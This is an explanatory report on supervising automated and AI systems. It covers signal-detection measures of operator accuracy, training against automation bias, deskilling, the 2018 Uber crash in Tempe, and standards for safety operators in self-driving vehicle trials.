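The fall in overall accuracy from 84% to 72% does not show what happened either, because she could be seeing errors less clearly or she could have become more suspicious. These two causes need different remedies. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises studies that report only accuracy and how often people agree with the AI, because those measures do not separate the two. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 paper on overseers (not the 2019 paper of the same name), sets out two rival predictions about what happens when an AI shows more of its working. The extra detail might make errors more convincing,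 which would lower *d′*, or it might make overseers more doubtful, which would move *c* towards rejection.

A shift towards rejection can be justified. As *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains, the best criterion depends on the harms and benefits of each outcome. In the example, training prevents 4 missed errors and causes 16 needless rejections, so it is worthwhile if a missed error does more than 4 times as much harm as a needless rejection. A missed tumour probably does more than 4 times as much harm as a needless second look at a scan.

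That calculation changes if errors are rarer in service than in the test. Out of 1,000 outputs with 10 errors, the same rates would mean 2 fewer missed errors and 198 more needless rejections. A missed error would then have to do more than 99 times as much harm as a needless rejection for that to be an improvement. The rates may also change, because people become less inclined to report a target as it becomes rarer. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in cluttered images. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. A test in which a fifth of the outputs are wrong may therefore overestimate how many errors operators will catch in service.

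When a system raises alarms, the evaluator should calculate *d′* and *c* separately for cases with and without an alarm. An operator should be more willing to suspect a problem after a reasonably reliable alarm, so her criterion should differ between the two. An evaluator who combined the cases would miss that an operator obeys every alarm and never looks for a problem without one.

The formulas give no finite value if an operator rejects all the wrong outputs or none of the correct ones, because *z*(1) and *z*(0) are infinite. A common correction, which *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses, replaces a proportion of 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n* and 0 with 0.5/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases. A score of 20 out of 20 becomes 0.975, and 5 out of 5 becomes 0.9. Two flawless operators can therefore get different values of *d′* just because one saw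 more errors. The formulas also assume that the evidence for wrong and correct outputs follows bell curves of equal width, which evaluators seldom check.

A low *d′* can result from the display or from the operator. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes between whether signs of a problem are available to the operator and whether they can detect them. If the display gives no hint that an output is wrong, nobody could score well, and training would not help.

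### Measuring the team

The measures so far mostly describe the operator. Section 5.4.3 of the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) gives a broader list for people and machines working together. It says testers should check that it is clear who has authority and how control passes between person and machine. They should measure how well both perceive the situation, understand it and foresee what comes next, and whether each gives the other the necessary information in time, including through gestures, speech and visual signals. The suggested metrics include accuracy, response time and how closely the team follows the commander's intent. Testers should also check whether results get worse when operators are stressed, overloaded or tired.

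The tests vary with the operator's role. If she must approve each action, testers focus on whether the interface lets her make an informed decision. If she supervises the system, they test whether it detects anomalies and alerts her, and whether she responds well. An operator may handle every alert perfectly and still miss a failure that triggers no alert, so testers also need to introduce failures of this kind.

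The summary of the Department's guidebook lists among the main difficulties that its models and measures of human-autonomy teaming are "not yet comprehensive or mature". Elsewhere the guidebook says that evaluation needs more than questionnaires, and that accuracy and reaction time may not capture how people perform in complex settings, although section 5.4.3 suggests measuring both. That section also acknowledges that its methods assume predictable human responses, which may not hold under stress. It recommends standardised measures of situation awareness so that testers can compare results, but for further guidance it refers them to Green and colleagues, who argue against one-size-fits-all measures. Testers could reconcile the two by standardising the procedure, such as when to freeze a simulation and how to score each level of awareness, while writing new questions for each system.

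In a 2021 IDA briefing, Wojton and colleagues divide measures of the team into *capability*, which is what the team can do when it arrives at the test, *interaction*, which is how its members work together during the test, and *performance*, which is what results. They apply a similar division to the people and the machines individually. The operator's mental model counts as capability, her situation awareness and trust as interaction, and her reliance as performance. Evaluators can therefore test understanding before the trial, ask about awareness and trust during it, and count accepted and rejected outputs at the end.

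The briefing's example is a rescue in which a drone finds survivors in a collapsed building, a robot pulls them out and a human medic treats them. If a badly injured survivor waits too long, the outcome shows that the team failed but not why. The drone may have sent the wrong location, the robot may have fetched people in the order the drone found them, or the medic may not have known that someone worse was coming. Measuring information accuracy, joint priorities and team awareness would help distinguish these causes, which need different repairs. Testing the drone, robot and medic separately could miss all three problems.

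Wojton and colleagues also warn against assuming that more teamwork is better. They cite research in which team performance rose as members intervened more in each other's work, then fell when they intervened too much. An evaluator who counts interventions therefore also needs to know how many were necessary. *H* and *F* provide that information for an operator who accepts or rejects outputs.

The IDA framework is better for finding out why a team failed, and the guidebook is better for planning, because it links the tests to the operator's role and acknowledges their cost. With either one, the tester still has to choose what to measure. The IDA briefing defines dozens of measures, and a tester who collects them all from a handful of crews will find some impressive differences by chance. Before the trial, she would do better to pick a few measures, each tied to a decision the operator has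 to make, and to state what result would lead her to change the machine, the display or the training.

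## Training operators to supervise

If a test shows that operators miss failures, the cheapest remedy is often a longer or better course. Courses can be designed to change several things about an operator, and improving one may do little for the others.

| Training | What it tries to change | Example for the self-steering car |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | What the operator knows | A manual that lists where the car stops steering |
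| Practice with the working system | Skill with the controls and a feel for normal behaviour | An hour on the motorway with an instructor |
| Planned exposure to failures | What the operator expects, and so how often she checks | A simulator drive in which the steering cuts out without a chime |
| Feedback on reliance | The operator's picture of her own habits | A list of the times she took over needlessly or too late |
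| General education about AI | Beliefs about AI systems in general | A lecture on why learned systems fail on unfamiliar images |

### Showing trainees the failures

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people supervise a simulated process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Participants who experienced rare failures of the aid during training later looked up significantly more information than the others before accepting its diagnoses, though some still checked too little. The participants who later followed a false recommendation tended to be those who checked least. This suggests that the training could reduce such errors, but the researchers demonstrated only that it improved checking.

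In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested a different failure on 23 engineering students. The students ran the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft with an aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and proposed repairs. The researchers told all of them that the aid might fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid failed to flag two of the ten faults for one group and made no errors for the other. In the 100-minute test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one.

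When the aid first missed a fault during the test, 80% of the students who had only been warned overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the rates were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned about as much from one miss as the second group had from training. Trained students, however, experienced their first miss in a lesson, which matters if a first miss in service could kill someone.

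At the end of the test, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with little difference between the two groups. Experiencing misses had taught students to look for faults when the aid reported no fault, but not to doubt its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues cite a 2006 report in which training with false diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them look for faults when the aid reported none.

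Experiencing a false diagnosis can also reduce errors. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 students a similar aid and told them to always check it. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the session was wrong. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final false one.

| Earlier experience of failure | Overlooked a fault the aid missed | Followed a false diagnosis |
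|---|---|---|
| Missed faults (Bahner and colleagues) | 18%, against 80% without it, at the first miss | No difference between groups |
| A false diagnosis (Reichenbach and colleagues) | Not tested | 4.5%, against 20.4% without it |

The difference in the bottom row comes from 11 students (2 against 9), so its size is uncertain. The early failure happened at most about two hours before the final one, in the same session, so the experiment does not show how long the lesson lasts.

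Five of those 11 students had looked up all the information they needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong. When Reichenbach and colleagues questioned them afterwards, four seemed not to have taken in what they had looked at. A course that rewards trainees for opening the right displays could therefore teach them to open displays without taking in the readings. An instructor can guard against this by asking trainees what the readings were and whether they fitted the diagnosis.

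In another experiment, participants took a three-hour test a week after training. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very likely to follow it when it misdiagnosed a fault. The groups trusted the aid to different degrees after training, but these differences disappeared during the test. Failure training may therefore need to be repeated, and it needs to cover each function of the system.

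The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. The second conclusion fits these experiments well, since most students who practiced with a flawless aid were unprepared for its first miss. The first is right only if "prevent" means "eliminate", because Reichenbach and colleagues' students still made errors after an earlier failure, but far fewer.

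### Instruction and practice for drivers

Most car owners will never take a course in a simulator, so researchers have tested what a manual or a short tutorial can do. Yannick Forster and colleagues (2019) gave each of 24 people an owner's manual, an interactive tutorial or only general information about an automated driving system, then had them use the system in a simulator. Both the manual and the tutorial improved people's understanding of the system and their ability to operate it. With about eight people in each group, the experiment was too small to show reliably which was better. It also didn't test whether people who understood the system would catch an unexpected failure. In the study by Victor and colleagues, 28% of drivers hit an object in the lane even though they had learned that they must watch for such objects.

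Sebastian Hergeth and colleagues (2017) compared instruction with experience in a simulator study of 110 drivers. Before the main drive, participants read a description of the car's takeover requests, experienced one, did both, or did neither. This preparation affected how well they handled the first request in the drive, but not the second. As in the spacecraft simulation, handling one event largely made up for missing training. However, these drivers received a request to take over, so the results may not apply to a car that fails without warning.

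The first description a driver reads of a system can affect their trust in it for weeks. Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems (2013) divided 51 people into three groups and gave each a different description of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. One description was correct, one left out potential problems, and one included problems that never occurred. Participants then drove with the same system three times over six weeks. Their beliefs about it converged as they gained experience. Trust rose steadily among people who had read the correct description, but fell among those whose description had left out problems that they then met. Manufacturers may therefore be more likely to put customers off by omitting a system's faults than by listing them.

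With experience, drivers can also forget what they learned from a manual. In a later study, Beggiato and colleagues (2015) had 15 people drive a real car with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. The limitations that drivers had read about but never encountered tended to drop out of their mental models. The sample was small and had no comparison group, but the result is a serious problem for written instruction, because the rarer a failure is, the more likely drivers are to forget that it can happen.

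Teaching people about automation bias has mixed effects. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and two colleagues reported that it reduced the errors people made by following wrong advice, but not those they made by missing problems the automation had not flagged. Pairs of people were as likely as individuals to make both kinds of error. Telling people to be sceptical of advice helps less when no advice appears, because they then need a routine for deciding what to check and how often.

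### Feedback on reliance

An operator who follows a wrong recommendation often never learns that it was wrong, especially if the harm appears later or somewhere else. Feedback is meant to correct this by showing her when she should have accepted the machine's output and when she should not have.

Failure training usually includes some feedback, which makes the effect of the failures themselves hard to isolate. Bahner and colleagues had their students record every fault they noticed, and an experimenter told them after each 20-minute block how well they had done. The students who had experienced misses may have improved because the aid had failed, because the experimenter told them they had overlooked the failure, or both. Adding two groups to the experiment, one given failures without feedback and the other feedback without failures, could separate these causes.

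Gaole He, Lucie Kuiper and Ujwal Gadiraju (2023) tested a tutorial on 249 people who answered questions with advice from an AI system. The tutorial showed them that the advice could be wrong and helped them judge their own ability more accurately. People who had overestimated themselves relied on the AI more appropriately afterwards, but the tutorial may have made reliance worse among those who had underestimated themselves.

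That result is a reason not to give every operator the same feedback. Operators who accept too much need to see the errors they missed, while those who reject too much need to see the correct outputs they rejected. An instructor can distinguish the two groups with the signal detection measures, which account for both kinds of mistake.

### Teaching people about AI

The evidence that general courses on AI improve supervision is weak. These courses appeal to large organisations because everybody can take the same one, whatever system they use.

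Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each respondent identified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from pictures. In most rounds, they then received advice attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience.

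Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model predicted that people with the least background would change their answer 20% of the time after AI advice. This rose to 25% for people with more background, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If this comparison holds, a short course could make operators more credulous than no course would.

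The drop at the highest scores is less certain than the 16% figure suggests, because three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 and nobody scored above 0.9. The figure appears to come from extending the fitted curve to a score of 1. At 0.9, the published coefficients give about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. The survey also did not assign people to learn about AI, so those who had learned about it may have differed from the rest in other ways. The results are a reason to test whether short courses cause overconfidence, but they do not show that the courses do.

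Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where all students learn something about AI. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and sex, the rates were about 8% and 18%.

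Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference, and several other factors could explain it. The public answered in 2022, mostly before people had used chatbots, and the cadets in 2025. The cadets all attended a selective American academy, while the public came from nine countries. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. Guessing would score about 52% because there were only two possible answers, so many members of the public had little reason to prefer their own answer to the advice. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but it cannot adjust for everything that made the cadets better at the task or more willing to try. In the combined sample, people with more background in AI were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice, which counts against AI education as the explanation.

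Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of rounds. They say they looked only at rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but the number of rounds is about twice what that restriction should leave. The figures therefore seem to include rounds in which people were already right and the AI agreed with them, so they had nothing to change. If so, the figures are weak evidence of whether the cadets were too suspicious of good advice.

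*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. The doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

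Doctors who received the planted errors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points across all six cases, but only three of the cases contained errors. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, they lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the cases that contained them. The researchers wrote the errors, so a newer model would not necessarily have changed the result, although newer models may make such errors less often.

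The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to bad advice. It cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. It also had no group working without AI, so the 14-point difference mixes two effects. Some doctors may have followed a wrong recommendation, which is automation bias. Others may have ignored it and done worse only because they lacked the good advice the control group received. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to take the course or not, then gave them correct advice, wrong advice or none, would separate these effects and show whether the training helped.

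### Losing skills

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people who mostly monitor a machine lose the skill to take over from it. A 2025 colonoscopy study provided some of the first evidence on whether this happens in clinical work with AI.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. They used it for only some examinations, depending on the date. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

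| Colonoscopies | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without using it | 648 | 22.4% |

The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. If the fall reflects worse detection, the doctors missed adenomas in 6 more patients out of every 100.

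But nobody assigned some centres to adopt AI and others to wait, so other changes at the same time could explain the fall. The centres became much busier, doing 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three, including those with AI, and hurried doctors may find fewer growths. The patients may also have differed in ways the records did not capture. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower share than they had found unaided before it arrived. If the only change were a loss of unaided skill, AI should have compensated for it.

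If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have begun to search the image less actively because they were used to the AI marking things for them, rather than lost their skill at recognising adenomas. Three months is a short time to forget something practised more than 2,000 times. Retraining in how to recognise an adenoma would not fix a habit of searching less actively. To find out which had happened, researchers could show the doctors still images of suspicious growths and ask them to classify each one. The doctors would do worse than before only if they had lost the skill.

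A better design would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres first and track unaided performance at every centre. Hospitals often install new equipment in stages, so this need not cause much delay.

### Building expertise in air-defence crews

The Patriot incidents showed that air-defence crews need more than skill with the controls. Afterwards, the commander of Fort Bliss, the Texas Army post where Hawley's team worked, asked the Army Research Laboratory why operators seemed to trust the automation absolutely. The researchers spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. They recommended giving operators a real role in overseeing the system and reconsidering how much expertise the job requires.

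*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) distinguishes *routine expertise*, which is enough when the system works as it should, from *adaptive expertise*, the ability to cope when the automation is wrong or the situation does not match any drill. Adaptive expertise builds on routine expertise, so crews need to master the basics before instructors give them scenarios designed to confuse them.

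For routine expertise, Hawley and colleagues recommend improvements in six areas:

- analysing the job and its tasks, so that the course teaches what operators really do
- the content of practice scenarios and how instructors deliver them
- standards of performance that say what counts as good enough
- the time allowed for people to reach those standards
- the qualifications of instructors
- feedback through after-action reviews, in which a crew goes over what it did and why.

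They are particularly critical of courses that move everyone on together instead of waiting until each person can do the job. They also object to relying on free-play exercises, which have no particular teaching aim, at the expense of deliberate practice. A crew could finish an exciting simulated battle without seeing the false missile track that it most needs to recognise.

Hawley and colleagues want crews to make each decision to fire or not to fire through conscious problem solving, rather than by going along with the system. To that end, they quote the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory group, which called for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The spacecraft experiments support that advice, since students who had only been told that the aid might fail usually overlooked its first miss.

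Hawley and colleagues did not test the course they proposed, and they doubted that the Army would adopt it without larger changes. They named as obstacles the time available for training, the way soldiers progress between jobs, traditional teaching methods and soldiers' motivation. An army that moves soldiers to new posts soon after they become competent will keep relying on beginners, even if the training is good.

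### Content, practice and refreshers

The experiments most strongly support courses about the specific machine. The course should cover every function the operator relies on, how each can fail, and which reading would reveal the failure. For an aid that raises alarms and recommends repairs, trainees should experience at least one missed alarm and one false recommendation, because experiencing one does little to prepare them for the other. A general introduction to AI may be a useful start, but none of these experiments shows that it can replace training on the specific machine.

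The failure should come without warning after a period of normal operation, as in a first-failure test. Afterwards, the instructor should ask the trainee what she saw and what she concluded, then show her what she missed.

Practice sessions need a much higher failure rate than ordinary service, because trainees would otherwise take years to see enough failures. Trainees may then learn to reject everything. Instructors can limit this by including plenty of correct outputs, some of them odd-looking, and marking trainees down for rejecting them. They should also tell trainees how often the system fails in service.

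There is little evidence on refresher training. Within two months, drivers in Beggiato and colleagues' study began to lose track of limitations they had not encountered, so two months is a sensible first guess for when to give a short refresher on rare failures. The right interval probably depends on the task and on how often operators encounter failures at work. An organisation with enough operators can find its own interval by randomly assigning them to face a staged failure one, three or six months after training. If those tested at six months miss many more failures than those tested at three, six months is too long to wait for a refresher.

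Refreshers on manual work need a separate schedule, since an operator may still be good at spotting a failure after she has lost the skill to take over. Occasional work without the machine may not be enough to maintain that skill. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did nearly half their colonoscopies without it, yet their unaided detection rate fell. Unaided sessions should therefore include a measured result, such as the share of known growths a doctor finds in recorded examinations, so that a decline shows up before a missed growth becomes cancer.

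## Selecting, training and monitoring safety operators in live trials

Safety operators take over before an unfinished system hurts anyone, and they record what it did wrong so that engineers can fix it. Sherman Seng, who supervises a self-driving shuttle in Singapore, sits behind the wheel ready to take control and notes each time the shuttle brakes abruptly, turns sharply or stops without its hazard lights on, according to The Straits Times' *No hands on steering wheel, but fully alert*.

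A safety operator's two jobs, preventing accidents and helping to test the system, can conflict. An operator who takes over early keeps people safer, but the engineers don't find out what the car would have done. Making notes also takes the operator's eyes off the road. One solution is to put two people in the car, which Uber did until autumn 2017.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

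| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "other" and "vehicle" | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | |
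| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around, and holds back braking for one second | |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) | |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's training course prepared operators for them. Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. The software gave no alert when the pause began. When the pause ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, not to make one less severe.

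Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. That left the operator as the last safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down 34% of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

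The Uber operator had completed a three-week training course, and the company's programme included track exercises in which motorised dummies stood in for jaywalking pedestrians. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber had given her a performance award a few months earlier. The NTSB concluded that her knowledge of the system was not a factor in the crash, so more lessons about the software would probably not have prevented Herzberg's death.

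The operator's log would not have warned anyone either. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted her that the automation was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, recorded the event on the car's tablet and soon switched the automation back on. A supervisor who read only that entry would have concluded that she was doing her job well.

### The operator's part and the company's

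The NTSB, which does not determine legal fault, gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against complacency, all of which it traced to the company's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

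Uber's decision to remove the second crew member contributed to the oversight problem. Until autumn 2017, a colleague in the passenger seat had recorded events on a laptop while the operator watched the road. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do. It also removed someone who could have spotted a hazard or reminded her of her responsibilities, and who would probably have objected to the television show she was watching.

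Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because so few checks found so many violations, the company had good reason to check the other operators' recordings too. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched this operator's recordings before the crash.

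The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That is plausible, but her phone began streaming at 9:16 pm, a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so she did not gradually lose concentration during that drive. If complacency was the cause, it had probably developed over her earlier, uneventful laps. An alarm that sounded whenever she looked away could have interrupted the distraction whatever its cause.

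Uber resumed public testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also limited time in that seat to four hours per shift. The NTSB recommended that Arizona approve tests only after experts had reviewed the company's plan for dealing with inattentive operators.

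### Procedures since the crash

In November 2019 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a voluntary best practice for companies that test self-driving cars. AVSC (2019) recommends roughly the following procedure:

1. Choose licensed drivers with at least three years' experience and no serious traffic violations in the past three years. Test their driving, screen them for drugs and check their criminal records. Interview them to find people who are interested in technology but expect it to fail.
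2. Teach them to drive the car manually, in a classroom and then on a closed track, including how to make evasive manoeuvres. They must pass a written exam and a driving test before they go on.
3. Teach them how the automated system works and where its sensors are weak. On the track, let them see its normal behaviour, then introduce faults that force them to take over. A simulator can stand in for the most dangerous cases.
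4. Test them again, in writing and on the track, and keep anyone who fails off public roads.
5. Start them on public roads under supervision, perhaps as a passenger or co-driver. Experienced staff check their skills in increasingly complex traffic before they work unsupervised. Never introduce faults on a public road.
6. Set maximum working hours in writing, with a 15-minute break for every two hours of automated driving.
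7. Monitor operators' attention, preferably with an immediate warning when they look away. If the equipment cannot give one, review the recordings regularly.
8. Brief crews at least once a day on software changes and known limitations. Re-test them periodically on the current hardware and software, give them refresher courses, and retrain anyone whose skills have slipped or who has been away for a long time.
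9. After each trip, record every unplanned intervention and its outcome, and have a separate team review any new kinds of event that the crew flagged.

Before the crash, Uber was already doing much of what steps 1 to 5 describe. Step 6 would not have helped, because the operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes that evening. Step 7 might well have helped. AVSC acknowledges there is no definitive research on shift limits for safety operators, so it refers companies to the limits for pilots, train crews and commercial drivers.

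AVSC recommends a crew of at least two during early testing. It also points out that operators have to stay vigilant for longer as the technology improves and failures become rarer. A company could follow this advice and remove the second operator just when the first is most likely to stop paying attention. It would be safer to keep both until the company has shown, with staged failures on a test track, that one operator catches as many failures as two do.

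Step 8 is also easy to do badly. A briefing tells operators that the software has changed, but Victor and colleagues' experiment showed that people can know about a limitation and still not act on it. When an update changes how the car behaves around cyclists, for example, operators should experience the new behaviour on a track, including at least one failure. Refreshers also give operators practice at taking over, which matters because they may otherwise lose their skills. Atlantico's *Les «conducteurs de sécurité» à bord des robotaxis Uber* (2026) raises this concern about safety operators who only watch.

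SAE International, an engineering standards body, incorporated AVSC's advice into the December 2020 edition of its standard J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*, and reclassified the document from an information report to a recommended practice (SAE International, 2020). Under the standard, companies should keep procedures and records that others can audit, and data good enough for investigators to analyse after a crash.

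A company that decides whether its own operators pass may be tempted to pass them when it is short of staff. Outside checks reduce that risk. In 2021 the certification firm TÜV SÜD audited how the self-driving car developer Argo AI selected, trained and oversaw its test drivers, according to AVSC. SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification*, published in July 2026, sets up a skill endorsement for individual operators, and an independent administrator keeps the records.

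In Britain the corresponding guide is PAS 1884, which AI Standards Hub's *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling* (2021) lists as published in November 2021. BSI, the UK's national standards body, describes it in *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling* as guidance on operators' responsibilities, skills and training, and on how companies should monitor them. It covers only operators who are inside the vehicle or can see it directly from outside, and it is not a certification scheme. ISHN's *BSI makes PAS 1881 2026 update draft available for public consultation* reports that BSI has also released a draft 2026 edition of PAS 1881, another standard in the same series.

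### Singapore's shuttles and remote supervision

Grab opened a self-driving shuttle service to the public in Punggol, a district of Singapore, in April 2026, and ComfortDelGro opened one there in June. Each vehicle still has to carry a safety operator. CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* describes how ComfortDelGro trained Seng, a safety operator. He spent a month in Singapore driving manually and in automatic mode, then three weeks in Guangzhou, China, where pedestrians walked across his path and motorcycles came at him at high speed.

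This training is longer than the Uber operator's three-week course, but Seng also works long days. He starts at about 8 am and usually finishes at about 6.30 pm, although this includes briefings, vehicle checks and cleaning. He gets up to stretch every two hours, as his father, a taxi driver, advised.

Uber required its operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. In Singapore, Grab's trainers told Sarah Ahmad, now a supervisor of safety operators, to put her hands on her lap. Hands on the lap have farther to travel in an emergency, but hovering for hours is tiring, and operators may stop doing it when nobody is checking. Neither company has shown which position works better. A fair test would be to time operators' responses to staged failures on a track after two hours of uneventful supervision.

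Engineers have changed the shuttle's software in response to Ahmad's reports. Earlier in 2026, she told them that the shuttle braked too harshly at red lights, and they made it approach traffic lights more slowly. On another occasion, the shuttle did not respond when a traffic marshal waved it past some roadworks, so she took over to get it moving again, rather than to prevent a collision. If a company counts such interventions together with emergency ones, the total will be hard to interpret.

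The companies hope to eventually remove the operator from the vehicle. Ahmad has already qualified to supervise several vehicles remotely, and Grab plans to expand its fleet from 10 to 50 within six months. For now, ComfortDelGro's William Tan oversees five vehicles from a control centre, but he has 12 safety operators working on board.

If no one had been on board, a remote operator could not reliably have saved Herzberg. The operator would have had the same 2 to 4 seconds, minus any video delay, and might have been watching a different car. Remote supervision can work only if the vehicle can make itself safe while it waits for help. Even then, the number of vehicles per operator matters. Suppose each vehicle needs help 2% of the time, independently of the others. With five vehicles, two or more need help at once about 0.4% of the time. With 20 vehicles, this happens about 6% of the time,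 or roughly 16 times as often. The real figure could be higher, because a rainstorm or network fault can stop many vehicles at once.

### What a count of interventions shows

Companies and regulators often judge software by the number of interventions per kilometre, but the terminology is ambiguous. California counts a *disengagement* when the technology fails or when safety requires the driver to take over. People also use the word for switching off the automation at the end of a test or before a break, so AVSC avoids it.

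Even under a stricter definition, the count would still depend on the operator. Suppose two operators each supervise the same software for 10,000 km, and each meets five situations that need an intervention. The cautious operator does not know that the car brakes late but safely behind buses, so she takes over every time it does this. The lax operator wrongly believes that the car handles cyclists well.

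| Invented results over 10,000 km | Cautious operator | Lax operator |
|---|---|---|
| Needed interventions made | 5 | 3 |
| Needed interventions missed | 0 | 2 |
| Needless interventions | 15 | 3 |
| Logged interventions per 1,000 km | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Rate after replay of logged interventions | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Rate after a complete search of the recordings as well | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the company replaced the cautious operator with the lax one when it released a new version, interventions would fall by 70% without any improvement in the software. The two misses might not appear in the log if the cyclists swerved out of the way, for example. A single operator's caution can also change. If safety operators lose trust after failures, as Correa-Jullian and colleagues' volunteers did, a week with many failures could make them intervene more often even though the software hasn't changed.

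*Replay* helps engineers separate needed from needless interventions. They load the car's recorded sensor data from the seconds before the takeover into a simulator, remove the operator's action, and let the same version of the software continue driving. If the simulated car hits something, or passes closer than a margin they set in advance, they count the intervention as needed. In the invented case, this removes all 18 needless interventions. But engineers cannot replay an intervention that never happened, so the lax operator's rate stays at 0.3, which still makes the software look better than it is.

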